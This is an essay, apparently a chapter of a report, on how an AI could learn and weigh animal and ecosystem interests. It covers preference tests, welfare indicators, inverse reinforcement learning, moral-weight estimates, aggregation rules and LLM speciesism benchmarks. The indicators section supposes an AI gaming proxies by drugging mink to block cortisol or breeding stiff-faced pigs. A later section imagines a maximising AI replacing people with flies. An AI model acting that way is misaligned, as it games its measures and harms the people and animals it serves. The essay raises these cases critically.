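The result of a preference test can depend on the apparatus. Pfefferle, Talbot and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals*, describe mice that had strongly preferred almond milk to apple juice in earlier tests. When researchers put the two drinks at opposite ends of a T-shaped maze, the mice visited both ends about equally and hardly drank anything. An AI with only the maze data might conclude that the mice had no preference.

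A single choice also doesn't show how much an animal prefers one thing to another, so Pfefferle and colleagues combined many choices. They offered six macaques all ten possible pairs of five drinks: banana juice, grape juice, water, salt water and bitter quinine. They tested each pair twice, swapping the bottles in case a monkey favoured one side, and used the results to place each drink on a scale from 0 to 1. They also proposed measuring how often choices are circular (A over B, B over C, but C over A) and how poorly the group's ranking fits its individual members. Testing every pair soon becomes impractical as options are added, because 100 options would make 4,950 pairs.

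Researchers can measure the strength of a preference more directly by making the animal work for what it wants. They then calculate the elasticity of its demand, a measure borrowed from economics. If a mink visits a compartment 40 times a day and doubling the weight of the door reduces this to 36, the elasticity is ln(36/40) ÷ ln 2 ≈ −0.15, so the mink treats the compartment almost as a necessity. If visits fall to 10, the elasticity is ln(10/40) ÷ ln 2 = −2, so the mink treats it more as a luxury.

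The biologist Georgia Mason used this method to study mink on fur farms. Defenders of the farms had argued that healthy mink that bred well must have adapted to their cages. *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink* (Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough, 2001) reports an experiment with 16 mink. According to the researchers' manuscript, *The welfare of fur-farmed mink*, each animal had an ordinary farm cage with doors to seven compartments. One contained a pool 1.5 metres long and 20 centimetres deep. Five others contained a raised platform, a nest of hay, toys, a plastic tunnel, or new objects each day, such as traffic cones. The last was empty, to show how much the mink valued the extra space alone. The researchers set the doors at six weights, from zero to 1.25 kilograms, for a week each.

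The mink valued the pool most on every measure, including the heaviest door they would open and how consistently they kept visiting as the doors got heavier. In total, they pushed 17 per cent more weight to reach it than their second favourite compartment, according to Science News' *Consumer survey*. They still wanted to swim even though they had lived in farm conditions from birth and farmers had bred mink in captivity for over seventy generations.

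How hard an animal will work for something can change during the day. In *Dairy cows value access to pasture as highly as fresh feed*, von Keyserlingk, Cestari and colleagues (2017) trained 22 cows to push open a gate, then made it 7 kilograms heavier each day until the cows gave up. The cows pushed 31.2 kilograms on average to reach pasture and 36.9 to reach fresh feed after milking, when they are keenest to eat. This difference was not statistically significant, though it might be in a larger trial. For pasture, the cows pushed about 29 kilograms in the evening but about 24 in the morning, probably because the sun makes them uncomfortably hot during the day. An AI that tested them only in the morning would underestimate how much they wanted to go out.

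People also choose what to offer the animals. If Mason and her colleagues had left out the pool, they would not have learned that it mattered more than hay. *Assessing Affective State in Laboratory Rodents to Promote Animal Welfare* also points out that an animal may prefer something but not suffer when it is missing.

Still, these tests are the closest thing to getting feedback from an animal rather than a human rater, and they are already partly automated. In Pfefferle's experiments, mice lived next to a cage that identified each mouse by a chip under its skin, let in one at a time and recorded every lick. An AI that ran a barn could offer its cows new choices every day and learn from what they did, but it could not use a weighted door to test an animal like a blue whale.

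### Heart rates, hormones and faces

Welfare scientists rely on indicators for animals they can't test in this way and for harms that no animal could choose to avoid. Ziesche divides these into functional indicators, such as stress hormones and signs of disease, and behavioural ones, such as movements and facial expressions. Scientists already use facial expressions to assess pain in some mammals. Camera traps and satellites can record wild animals from a distance. Injected microchips can track movement and body temperature, but somebody has to catch the animal first, which may be stressful for it.

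The mink show why no single indicator is enough. An AI that looked only at their good health and breeding would have concluded that the cages were fine. Mason and her colleagues also measured cortisol, a stress hormone, in the animals' urine. When they shut 14 of the mink out of the pool for a day, cortisol rose by 33.8 per cent on average. When they withheld food for a day, it rose by 50.0 per cent. Shutting the mink out of the hay nest or the empty compartment produced no increase.

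The rise in cortisol suggests that mink are distressed when they lose their pool, but part of it may come from running about. Cortisol also helps the body to release energy, and the mink whose cortisol rose most were also the ones whose activity rose most. Running about could itself be a sign of frustration, but we can't tell from cortisol alone. The case for the pool is convincing mainly because the demand test and the cortisol measurements both support it.

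Welfare scientists combine many indicators. Ziesche cites the five domains of David Mellor and C. S. W. Reid, which cover hunger and thirst, the surroundings, disease and injury, restrictions on behaviour, and mental states such as fear and pain. The list helps inspectors remember to check for boredom as well as injuries, but it doesn't provide a way to weigh one against the other. An AI would need to do that when, for example, a larger pen reduced boredom but led to more fights.

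An AI could also improve an indicator without making the animal better off. An AI told to lower cortisol could give every mink a drug that blocked the hormone, and one told to improve facial expressions could breed pigs with stiff faces. Ziesche thinks it would be best to measure the brain processes that correspond to feelings, but acknowledges that science is not yet advanced enough to do this. An AI working from raw data might find a pattern in the heart rates of a million cows that no human had noticed, but it would still need some reason to think that the pattern was good or bad for the cows.

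### Working backwards from behaviour

Ziesche suggests that an AI could analyse animal data with inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which scores situations or actions, and the machine learns behaviour that earns a high total score. In IRL, the machine starts with observed behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who set out the problem in 2000, said that one of their motives was to model human and animal learning, according to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

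Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, applied the method to *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long. They kept worms at 20°C with plenty of food, put 80 to 150 of them on a plate that was warmer at one end, and tracked them for an hour. The researchers used the temperatures the worms met, and how fast these were changing, to calculate what would explain their movements. Well-fed worms behaved as if they wanted to reach 20°C and stay there, while starved worms behaved as if they wanted to get away from the temperature at which they had gone hungry.

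The researchers describe the reward function as representing the worms' preference, but the calculation doesn't depend on whether a worm feels anything. One could calculate a reward function for a thermostat in the same way, so an AI can't use IRL to find out which beings are moral patients.

In *MA-UITD*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a more elaborate version on pairs of mice that got a reward only when both went to the same place. In each pair, one mouse came to lead and the other to follow. The calculated reward for leaders depended mainly on where they were, while the calculated reward for followers rose steeply as they got close to the leader. But staying close was also how followers got their actual reward, so the result doesn't show whether they liked company or cared only about what they would receive.

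A mouse might care about almost anything, so Zhang and colleagues limited the rewards their method could infer to ones that depend only on the two animals' positions and the distance between them. If a follower cared about the leader's smell, the method could only have represented this as a preference for a place or a distance. Zhang and colleagues don't claim to have found the mice's true rewards.

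### Three explanations of one hen

If a hen runs from a sunny yard into a dark shed with grain in it, she may want either the grain or the shade. An experiment can often resolve this kind of ambiguity, and here a farmer could move the grain. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, identified a worse ambiguity, which remains even if the AI can predict everything the agent will ever do. Behaviour depends both on what an agent wants and on how it turns its wants into actions, which they call its planner, but an observer sees only the behaviour.

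Imagine a hen that can stand on straw or on bare wire and always goes to the straw. Three explanations, adapted from their proof, fit her equally well:

| Explanation | Reward for straw | Reward for wire | How she chooses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wants straw | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher reward | Straw |
| She wants nothing | 0 | 0 | Goes to straw whatever the rewards are | Straw |
| She hates straw | −1 | 0 | Takes the lower reward | Straw |

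Watching her for longer won't show which explanation is right, because all three predict the same behaviour. But an AI that believed the first would give her straw, one that believed the second would see no reason to give her anything, and one that believed the third would put her on wire.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation wouldn't lead an AI to the first one, which most people would consider the only sensible one. A true account of a real hen would be long, because it would include her wants, her ignorance and her mistakes. An account in which she wants nothing and just behaves as she does would be shorter, and so would one in which she wants exactly what she does at every moment, mistakes included. Reversing both her wants and her way of choosing would turn the true account into its opposite and make it hardly any longer. Their argument is only partly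 formal, since the length of an explanation depends on the programming language used to write it, but it seems right for any ordinary programming language.

They conclude that designers have to add "normative assumptions" that no observation can supply. People can usually agree when another person is making a mistake, which suggests that they share such assumptions about one another. For the hen, we can appeal to evolution. If animals hated what harmed them, those that consistently sought what they hated would probably have died out, so we can reject the third explanation. This is a good argument, but it depends on biology and on a belief about how feelings work, neither of which the AI would have found in the record of where the hen stood. Ziesche's AI could avoid some human bias by working from raw data, but it would still need human assumptions.

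### The dog and the antifreeze

The first explanation is right about the straw, but it can be badly wrong when something harmful attracts an animal. Many car antifreezes taste sweet, and a dog that finds a puddle may drink enough to destroy its kidneys. If an AI sees most of a thousand dogs drink antifreeze and assumes that animals generally choose what is best for them, it will conclude that dogs value antifreeze and may give them more.

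Programmers often allow for mistakes by assuming that an agent chooses the better option most of the time and errs at random. This assumption fails for the dogs, because their mistake is systematic. Armstrong and Mindermann note that repeated mistakes of the same kind bias an inference that treats errors as random. Observing more dogs would only make the AI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

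If dogs eat something sweet that causes kidney failure, the AI would do better to infer that they want sweet things and don't know that this one is poisonous. But a dog that knew the danger and thought the taste worth dying for would behave the same way. To prefer the first explanation, the AI has to assume that kidney failure is bad for dogs and that they would avoid it if they could.

Ziesche recognises that an animal's behaviour can be a "deceptive indicator" of its welfare, for example when it eats unhealthy food or scratches its wounds. He proposes that the AI work out the animal's long-term values, much as coherent extrapolated volition would do for a human, and override the animal's less intelligent preferences. Vets already do something like this when they put a plastic cone round a dog's neck to stop it licking its stitches.

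An AI with this power could explain away any choice it disagreed with. A cow that pushes 31 kilograms to reach a field may pick up parasites there, and an AI that gave priority to health might decide that she would be better off in the barn. Defenders of fur farms reasoned similarly when they cited the mink's good health. If the AI is allowed to dismiss the cow's choice whenever it conflicts with her health, her behaviour can no longer be used to check the AI's idea of a good life.

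One possible rule would let an AI override an animal's choice only when the harm is severe and the animal has no way of learning about it. Drinking antifreeze clearly qualifies, since a dog may not survive to learn from the experience. A cow's choice between a field and another place doesn't qualify if she has spent weeks in both, because she knows a good deal about each. Rich food that shortens a dog's life by a year is a harder case. Somebody has to decide how much pleasure would make up for the lost year, and they can't work that out from the dog's appetite.

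### What machines can make of animal calls

Finding out what animals want or need would be much easier if they could tell us. Most alignment methods depend on someone communicating their preferences, and Korecki hopes that once we understand animals, we can "simply ask them" for theirs.

*NatureLM-audio* (Robinson, Miron and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that the Earth Species Project, a non-profit, built to analyse animal sounds. The researchers trained it on recordings of animals, human speech and music, paired with text. It can find calls in long recordings and can often identify species that were not in its training data. The researchers also want it to label what an animal is doing when it calls, but such labels have to start with somebody's interpretation. If someone describes a recorded bird as alarmed, the model will learn to describe similar sounds as alarm calls, even if that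 description was wrong.

Researchers from Project CETI study sperm whales, which exchange short patterns of clicks called codas. In 2024 they reported finding 18 rhythms and five tempos in 8,719 codas from the eastern Caribbean. They also found that whales gradually stretch or shorten codas and sometimes add an extra click. The whales combine these features, so their codas could carry much more information than biologists had thought. In 2025 Google announced DolphinGemma, a model trained on the Wild Dolphin Project's recordings of Atlantic spotted dolphins. It predicts the next sound in a sequence, much as a language model predicts the next word.

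These are real achievements, but finding the units of a communication system and predicting their order doesn't reveal what the units mean. Language models acquired an impressive command of human language largely through prediction, which is why Korecki thinks enough data might bring breakthroughs with animals. But we can judge what a language model writes because we already know the language. A model might produce perfect dolphin whistles without helping us understand them.

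To learn what a call means, researchers have to connect it with events. In an experiment on vervet monkeys in Kenya, published in 1980, Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler hid loudspeakers and played recorded alarm calls when no predator was there. Monkeys on the ground tended to run up trees after leopard calls, look up after eagle calls and look down after snake calls. This is strong evidence, but only about three calls in one species. Korecki points out that researchers have to repeat much of this work for each new species, and that animals also communicate through smell and movement. An AI could plan and analyse such experiments much faster than people can, but somebody would still have to watch what the animals did.

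A correct translation could still mislead an AI about what was good for the caller. Calls evolved because of their effects on listeners, and a call can have a useful effect without being accurate. A young cuckoo in a reed warbler's nest begs so rapidly that it sounds like a whole brood of warbler chicks, and its foster parents bring it more food. An AI that took the calls literally would conclude that several hungry chicks were in the nest. Even honest calls cover only what a species has had reason to communicate about. Sperm whales may have a coda that keeps a family together, but they are unlikely to have one about the speed of ships. An AI could learn more about whether ships should slow down from collisions and from how whales behave near engines.

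### Needs without preferences

Ziesche assumes that every species has a preference for self-preservation, whether or not its members are conscious. He would give this to the AI as an instruction, so that it could start protecting endangered species without delay. He also relies on it to stop the AI from ending animal suffering by painlessly killing all animals. The AI would not have learned this assumption from animals. A Pacific salmon swims upriver to spawn and dies soon afterwards. Its behaviour helps to continue the species, but that doesn't show that the salmon has any wish about how many salmon there will be. People may have good reasons of their own to save the species.

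The same is true, more obviously, of plants. An AI could measure a tree's water, growth and leaf colour, and could calculate a reward function from the way a shoot bends towards light. Korecki hopes that researchers will learn to read the chemical exchanges between roots and fungi, which could help people to restore forests. Some scientists claim that plants and fungi can remember, communicate or even be conscious, though Korecki notes that others dispute this. If plants and fungi are not conscious, a chemical signal may show that a tree is short of nitrogen without showing that the tree minds the shortage.

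Taylor would say that the tree still has a good of its own, which consists in surviving, growing and reproducing. These can conflict. Removing a marigold's dead flowers keeps it blooming longer but prevents it from setting seed. A bonsai pine may live for centuries in a pot, well watered and free of disease, and never grow taller than a child. An AI could predict the effects of every cut on either plant, but it couldn't learn from the pine whether a long life in a pot is better than a shorter one on a hillside, because the pine has no preference. The AI's designers would have to supply a standard of flourishing for pines. The life that pines usually lead in the wild would be a poor standard, because most wild pines die as seedlings.

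## How should the interests of different species be weighed?

An AI that knew, as well as anyone can, what is good for the people, birds and insects in a valley would still have to decide what to do when something that helps one of them hurts another. This is Baum's question of aggregation. Whoever drains a marsh, or leaves it wet, favours some creatures over others, even if, as people often say, nobody can compare such different creatures. An AI that managed land all over the world would make choices like this constantly.

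### Adding everything up

The simplest rule gives every option a score and picks the option with the highest:

W = Σ n · p · w · Δu

For each kind of being that an option affects, n is the number of individuals, p is the probability that they are sentient, w is their moral weight, and Δu is the change in each one's welfare. The AI multiplies these four values for each kind of being, then adds up the results (Σ). A convenient unit for Δu is a year at the best level of welfare that members of the species normally reach. The moral weight converts these years into human ones, so w is 1 for humans, and p is also 1.

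A designer who leaves out the weight w is still taking a position, because this sets w to 1 for everybody and counts a good day for a shrimp as much as a good day for a person. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) similarly argues that an ordinary AI system that optimises a plain average already reflects a position on who should get what.

### Where the weights come from

The best-known weights are in *Welfare Range Estimates*, by the philosopher Bob Fischer and his colleagues at the research organisation Rethink Priorities. They made two large assumptions. One is hedonism, the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life go well or badly. The other is unitarianism, the view that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them. Given both, a species' moral weight is its welfare range (the distance between the best and worst states its members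 can be in) relative to the human range.

Nobody can measure the intensity of a feeling directly, so the researchers started from what feelings might be for. If feelings help animals to learn and to choose between options, then animals that learn and choose in more complex ways may be capable of stronger ones. The researchers searched the literature on 11 farmed species for over 90 traits, such as parental care and the ability to drop a habit that has stopped paying off. They fed the results into several models, and adjusted for the chance that some animals experience more in each second than we do. Finally, they multiplied by the probability that the species is sentient. Some of the results, with a human as 1, are:

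| Species | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 |
| Chicken | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 |
| Octopus | 0.004 | 0.213 | 1.471 |
| Carp | 0 | 0.089 | 0.568 |
| Bee | 0 | 0.071 | 0.461 |
| Shrimp | 0 | 0.031 | 1.149 |
| Black soldier fly | 0 | 0.013 | 0.196 |
| Silkworm | 0 | 0.002 | 0.073 |

These figures already include the probability of sentience, so they stand for p·w in the formula. An AI that multiplied them by p again would discount animals twice.

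The figure for chickens, 0.332, compares how intense a chicken's feelings and a person's can be at a given moment. It doesn't mean that three hens are worth one person, partly because people live much longer. To show how to use the figure, Rethink Priorities supposes that caged hens are 50% as badly off as a hen can be, and cage-free hens 25%. Keeping one hen out of a cage for a year then gains the equivalent of 0.25 × 0.332 ≈ 0.083 years of healthy human life, so doing it for 12 hens gains about one year.

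The formula also needs an average over all the possibilities rather than the median. If there is a 5 per cent chance that a shrimp's weight is above 1.149, that chance alone adds at least 0.05 × 1.149 ≈ 0.057 to the average, which is nearly twice the median. An AI that used averages would therefore give shrimps much more weight than the middle column shows, because of the possibility that researchers understand least.

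### How far can anyone trust them?

*Animal welfare in non-anthropocentric cost-benefit analysis and social welfare functions* (Dusel and Wieck, 2025) collects estimates of chickens' weight that range from 0.332 down to about 0.000003, a factor of roughly 100,000. Most of the low estimates come from counting neurons. At a neuron-based weight of 0.0035, keeping about 1,140 hens out of cages for a year would match one healthy human year, compared with 12 hens at a weight of 0.332. The lowest estimate is approximately the square of another neuron-based figure, 0.0017, so much of the gap comes from a choice about how welfare grows with the number of neurons.

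Neurons are an attractive basis for comparing species because people can count them. *Is RP's Moral Weights Project too animal friendly?*, a critique by someone who runs a charity for humans, points out that pigs have about 1/200 as many neurons as we do, yet Rethink Priorities gives them half our weight. But *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project* argues that many neurons may do things like arithmetic that have little to do with feeling.

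The list of traits has a similar weakness. Researchers scored most traits as present or absent, so a shrimp and a bonobo could both get full marks for being social. Even a perfect list might show how many kinds of feeling an animal has but not how strong those feelings get. According to Dusel and Wieck, Fischer admits this. *The acuity problem*, a post from August 2026, raises the same doubt about animals that can tell many levels of pain apart. Telling these levels apart could help an animal choose well even if its worst pain is mild, much as a thermometer can have many marks and a short range.

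The critique about animal-friendliness estimates that four of the project's choices could together have made the weights between 5 and 500 times too high. Fischer replied that what matters is whether the choices were wrong, not whom they favoured, and that other choices went against animals. For example, the team assumed that an animal lacked a trait when there was no evidence either way, which probably lowered the scores of little-studied fish. His point is good, but it doesn't make the weights reliable. The project's later book gave 60 per cent credence to a model that adds up traits, 30 per cent to one based on the nervous system and 10 per cent to one on which every sentient species has the same range as humans. That last 10 per cent would keep any sentient animal's average weight at 0.1 or more even if the other two models put it at zero. The weights therefore depend almost entirely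 on whether 10 per cent was right, which nobody has a way to check.

Fischer claims more modestly, and with some confidence, that many farmed animals can probably have pains "that aren't that much less intense" than ours (*New open access book*). In the discussion of *Do we need a new Moral Weights Project?*, he adds that the figures become moral weights only if one accepts many contentious assumptions. Hedonism is probably not the most important of these assumptions. Rethink Priorities' *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates* argues that dropping it would change the differences between humans and animals by less than a factor of ten, because pleasure and pain matter a great deal on nearly any view.

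Unitarianism is the view that equal interests count equally, whatever species they belong to. The philosopher Shelly Kagan objects that if a mouse and a human were drowning and had equal interests at stake, it would be absurd to toss a coin to decide which to save. If he is right, an AI should discount the mouse's welfare even after allowing for how much the mouse can feel. But most of us picture a human who has more to lose than the mouse, such as forty more years with her children. Because it is hard to imagine the stakes as equal, the example is weaker evidence against unitarianism than it seems.

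The average weight given to an animal also depends on which species is used as the unit. Suppose a hen's weight relative to a human's is equally likely to be 1 or 0.01. The average is (1 + 0.01) ÷ 2 = 0.505, so a hen counts for about half a human. If the hen is the unit instead, a human is worth either 1 or 100 hens, which averages 50.5, so a hen counts for about a fiftieth of a human. The same beliefs therefore produce weights that differ by a factor of about 25. *Welfare and moral weights* argues for using human welfare as the unit, because our ideas of welfare come from our own experience. This seems sensible, and it gives animals the higher weight, but an AI that wasn't told which unit to use could end up with either.

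### An invented marsh

In a hypothetical case, an AI has to decide whether to drain a marsh for farmland. Draining it would benefit 1,000 people, harm 2,000 birds that nest there and kill a billion insects.

| Affected | n | p·w | Δu for each | Contribution to W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1 | +0.1 | +100 |
| Birds | 2,000 | 0.05 | −0.5 | −50 |
| Insects, if their lives are good | 1,000,000,000 | 0.00001 | −0.01 | −100 |
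| Insects, if their lives are bad | 1,000,000,000 | 0.00001 | +0.01 | +100 |

If the insects' lives are good, the total is 100 − 50 − 100 = −50, and the AI should leave the marsh alone. If their lives are bad, ending them is a benefit, so the total is 100 − 50 + 100 = +150, and the AI should drain it. The people and birds together contribute +50 in both cases, so the decision depends on whether an insect's life is worth living, which is what we know least about in the table. More exactly, the AI should drain the marsh unless an average insect has more than 0.005 units to lose, or a little under two days at its best.

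Higher weights make the problem worse. If the insects had the median weight that Rethink Priorities gives to silkworms, their contribution would be plus or minus 20,000, and the people and birds would hardly affect the total. If the birds had the weight of chickens, their loss would be 332, which would outweigh the people's gain even without counting the insects.

The table also counts only the insects alive now, though the marsh would have bred more every year. Some philosophers would count these lost generations too, which makes the insect term far larger. Others hold that a creature that never exists loses nothing, so only the killing matters. Dusel and Wieck report that this second view has the awkward consequence of giving nobody a reason to avoid creating animals that will be miserable.

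Lit Hub's *Will Humanity Ever Fully Include the Nonhuman World in Its Moral Circle?* presents a choice between saving ten elephants and saving ten million ants. The formula favors the ants if each has more than a millionth of an elephant's stake. That may be right, since we barely feel the difference between a million and a billion, and the inconveniently large number of insects is not a reason to dismiss them. But many people will think something has gone wrong if insects' interests decide nearly every question, and they may want a different rule.

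### Rights, priority and fixed shares

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that each way of combining the views of different groups of people expresses different moral priorities. Different ways of weighing the interests of species also express different moral priorities.

One alternative is to give individuals rights that no gain in total welfare can override. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) presents a way to align an AI to maximise total welfare while limiting the harm to any individual or group, and tests it on human preferences about matters such as kidney allocation. Suppose the limit for the marsh is 0.3 units. Draining it would harm each bird by 0.5 units, so the AI may not do so, regardless of the effect on the insects.

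But if the designers set the limit in human units, each bird loses only 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, and the AI may go ahead. The choice of unit has then reintroduced moral weights. A strict limit can also demand too much. If the marsh bred malaria and draining it would save fifty children, the birds' rights would still forbid it. A defender of rights can allow exceptions when enough is at stake, but then has to say how many birds a child outweighs. If insects also have rights, nobody may plough a field. To exclude them, the designers need to choose a probability of sentience at which full protection suddenly begins.

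Another approach gives priority to the worst off, so that a unit of welfare counts for more when it goes to someone who has little. Oscar Horta and Catia Faria have argued that this would shift a great deal of concern towards animals, since most animals are worse off than most people. Suppose a unit counts three times for a bird and ten times for an insect. The total for draining the marsh becomes 100 − 150 − 1,000 = −1,050 if the insects' lives are good and 100 − 150 + 1,000 = +950 if they are bad. The number of individuals now dominates the result more than it did without priority. A stricter version would consider only the single worst-off individual, so numbers would no longer matter. But that individual is probably an insect, and the AI would have to know how its life was going.

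The result changes if the AI measures how well off each animal is by the standards of its own kind. A healthy beetle is then doing well, and a half-starved heron is worse off than the beetle or the farmer. But Dusel and Wieck warn that such standards can hide suffering. If designers base the standard for dairy cows on the high-yield breeds that farmers now keep, a cow with sore feet may seem to be doing quite well by that standard.

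The designers could instead fix each group's share of influence in advance. Suppose people get 50 per cent, birds 30 per cent and insects 20 per cent, and the AI multiplies each share by the average change for members of that group. People contribute 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, birds 0.3 × (−0.5) = −0.15, and insects plus or minus 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002. The total is about −0.1 whether or not insects have good lives, so the AI keeps the marsh. Only this rule, of those considered here, gives a clear answer without weights or any knowledge of insects' lives.

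Giving each group a fixed share ignores how many members it has, so the answer would be the same if two birds nested in the marsh instead of 2,000. The result also depends on how the designers draw the groups. If they put birds and insects together as "animals" with a share of 50 per cent, the insects outnumber the birds and dominate the average. The animals then contribute only about 0.005 for or against draining the marsh, compared with 0.05 for people, and the AI drains it. Someone who wanted that result would only have to argue for a different list of groups.

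### A parliament of moral views

Designers who can't agree on a rule could use a moral parliament, in which delegates represent different ethical views and each view gets seats in proportion to how likely it is to be right. Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool* lets users apply this method to charitable donations, and *Navigating donation dilemmas* describes a version that divides money between chickens, fish, shrimps and insects.

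Suppose the marsh parliament has 100 seats. Anthropocentrists have 40 and vote to drain the marsh. Ecocentrists and defenders of animal rights have 15 each and vote to keep it. The other 30 belong to sentientists who follow the formula, so the outcome again depends on the insects, even though they have no seats. If the sentientists think insects have good lives, the marsh survives by 60 votes to 40, and if they think insects have bad lives, it is drained by 70 to 30.

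Bargaining may do better than voting. The delegates might agree to drain only a third of the marsh, where few birds nest, or the anthropocentrists might agree to leave this marsh alone in return for a new hospital road elsewhere. The designers would have to choose a procedure, and Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods* lists several, including acting on the view one thinks most likely. Under that procedure the AI would drain the whole marsh, because anthropocentrism has the most support here, though only 40 per cent.

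Instead of using delegates, an AI could multiply each view's score for an option by the probability that the view is right, then add up the results. This allows what philosophers call fanaticism. If a view with a 1 per cent chance of being right gives draining a score of minus a million, it contributes −10,000 to the total and decides the result. In a vote, the same view gets one seat, however extreme its scores. But this also makes voting crude, because a delegate with a strong objection counts no more than one with a mild objection.

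Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, think that a view should also count for less where circumstances make it unreliable. For example, a utilitarian's judgement depends on forecasts, so it deserves less trust when forecasts are poor. They show that this can lead an AI to choose an option that is worse on every view. Suppose utilitarians score drainage plan A at 10 and plan B at 9, while people who go by duties score them at 2 and 1. With equal credence in the two views, A wins by 6 to 5. But if the forecast for A is unreliable, and the AI cuts its credence in utilitarianism to 0.1 for that plan only, A's score falls to 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. B keeps its 5, so the AI picks B.

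This looks like a mistake here, though Szabo and Modgil regard it as a lesson about context and not necessarily one. A falls mainly because utilitarians give every plan high scores, so trusting them less makes any plan look worse. Doubt about a forecast is a good reason to revise it, but not to think utilitarianism is less likely to be true.

### Why a powerful optimiser needs better weights

Human committees often use rough weights without much harm. The head of global health and wellbeing grants at the foundation Open Philanthropy wrote, in a comment signed Emily, that a factor of ten is well within the margin of error when comparing charities for animals with charities for people. A committee this uncertain can divide its money among several options. It usually considers only a few options similar to what it already does, and someone objects if the formula recommends something absurd.

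A machine that simply maximises W does none of this. If it has a million pounds to spend, and each pound achieves 1.00 units for hens or 1.01 for fish, it gives everything to the fish. If the weight for fish was 2 per cent too high, all the money should have gone to the hens. The mistake loses only about 1 per cent of the good the machine could have done, so a small error in choosing between two ordinary charities does little harm when a machine makes it too.

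An error in a species' weight that is too small for a committee to notice can have a large effect when the machine's decisions affect the whole planet. In the marsh, an error of 0.00001 in the weight of an insect changes the total by 100 units. If each of the world's 20 quadrillion ants stands to gain or lose one unit, the same error changes the total by 200 billion. There are about 8 billion people, so if each person has a weight of 1, the error alone could give ants 25 times the weight of humankind.

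A powerful optimiser also searches through far more options than a committee does, and it tends to pick the ones it overrates. If all the options are equally good but the AI's estimate of each is off by a random amount, then on average it overrates the best-looking of 10 options by about 1.5 standard deviations, and the best-looking of a million by about 4.9. If a standard deviation is a factor of ten, which is not much for moral weights, it overrates the first by a factor of about 35 and the second by a factor of over 70,000. Errors in moral weights aren't independent in this way, because every plan that helps flies uses the same weight for flies. But if that weight is too high, the best-looking plans will nearly all be ones that help flies.

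An AI can also create the beings that score best. At a weight of 0.013, 77 contented soldier flies count for as much as one person in full health, and they need much less food and space. An AI with the power to decide who lives where would therefore have a reason to replace people with flies. No committee would do this, even if its calculations favored it. The weight was reasonable enough as a rough guide to treating flies on a farm, but using it to decide who should exist is a proxy failure.

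Better research on animals would reduce these errors but not eliminate them. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that even for humans alone, nobody knows the right formula for an AI to maximise, since people disagree about how much inequality matters and whether a larger population is better. Some people would certainly disagree with whatever the AI assumed on these questions. For this reason, Laukkonen and colleagues warn against treating well-being as a single objective to maximise, and would spread oversight among many institutions.

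A more cautious AI could take an irreversible step only if the step had good results under every reasonable set of weights. Draining the marsh fails this test. The test favors leaving the marsh alone, which lets the insects' suffering continue if their lives are bad. But waiting keeps both options open, as it does with McMahan's wolves. In the meantime, the AI could look for another way to give the 1,000 people their 0.1 units each, perhaps by improving the farms they already have.

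## How do present AI systems treat animals and ecosystems?

People ask language models for advice about animals and use them to book trips, buy goods and write plans. Researchers have therefore begun to test how these models treat animals and ecosystems. At first they mostly asked the models questions, but more recently they have also given them tasks. A model that expresses concern for animals in its answers may still harm them when it carries out a task, and a few words in its instructions can change the result completely.

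### Habits learned from people

AI systems learn largely from what people have written and photographed. In *Speciesist bias in AI* (2022), Hagendorff, Bossert and colleagues, including Peter Singer, argued that these systems therefore pick up how people discriminate between animals. They examined image recognition, language models and recommender systems. They mostly compared farm animals with pets, because a pig and a dog have similar capacities but people treat them very differently. The image systems had learned from pictures that gave a distorted view of some species. According to *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), the language models linked farmed animals to negative words.

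A model that treats pigs worse than dogs accurately reflects most people's views. Hagendorff and colleagues accept this, but want AI to reflect the world as it should be. Developers would then have to decide how the world should be, and people agree much less about how to treat animals than they do about racism.

Later models behaved the same way. *Speciesism in Natural Language Processing Research* (2024) reports that Delphi, a model built to make moral judgements, and several of OpenAI's GPT models did not reject speciesist practices. Adding an instruction against speciesism helped somewhat, especially with GPT-4.

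In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models to label 1,003 short remarks as speciesist or not, and as morally wrong or acceptable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the remarks, such as one from a shopper who loves a soft new pigskin jacket, and people checked them. On average, the models labelled 86 per cent of the remarks as speciesist but only 34 per cent as wrong. They labelled remarks about fur as wrong most often (49 per cent) and remarks about meat least often (28 per cent), which roughly matches Western opinion. Newer models did not consistently label more remarks as wrong. The figures for three successive versions of Claude Sonnet were 30, 19 and 21 per cent.

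The researchers chose only remarks they considered speciesist, so a model that called everything speciesist would have scored 100 per cent. The 34 per cent is how often models called practices such as wearing leather wrong. A person who found leather acceptable after careful thought would also score low.

### Humans, dogs and clever chimpanzees

The same team gave seven models questions that psychologists had already asked people. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 is the most speciesist, Americans averaged about 3.6 and the models between 1.8 and 3.3. But when asked which of two sinking boats to save, the models nearly always chose to save one human rather than 100 dogs or 100 pigs. American adults favoured humans less strongly than the models did, and children aged five to nine much less.

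In another dilemma, a human and a chimpanzee had the same illness and there was medicine for only one. People favoured the human even if the chimpanzee had greater mental abilities. All seven models showed no preference when the abilities were equal, and five favoured the chimpanzee when it was more able. Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models give weight to mental capacity rather than to species. This might benefit chimpanzees, but nearly all the models also favoured a more able human over a less able one, and it would be alarming if a hospital chose between patients on that basis.

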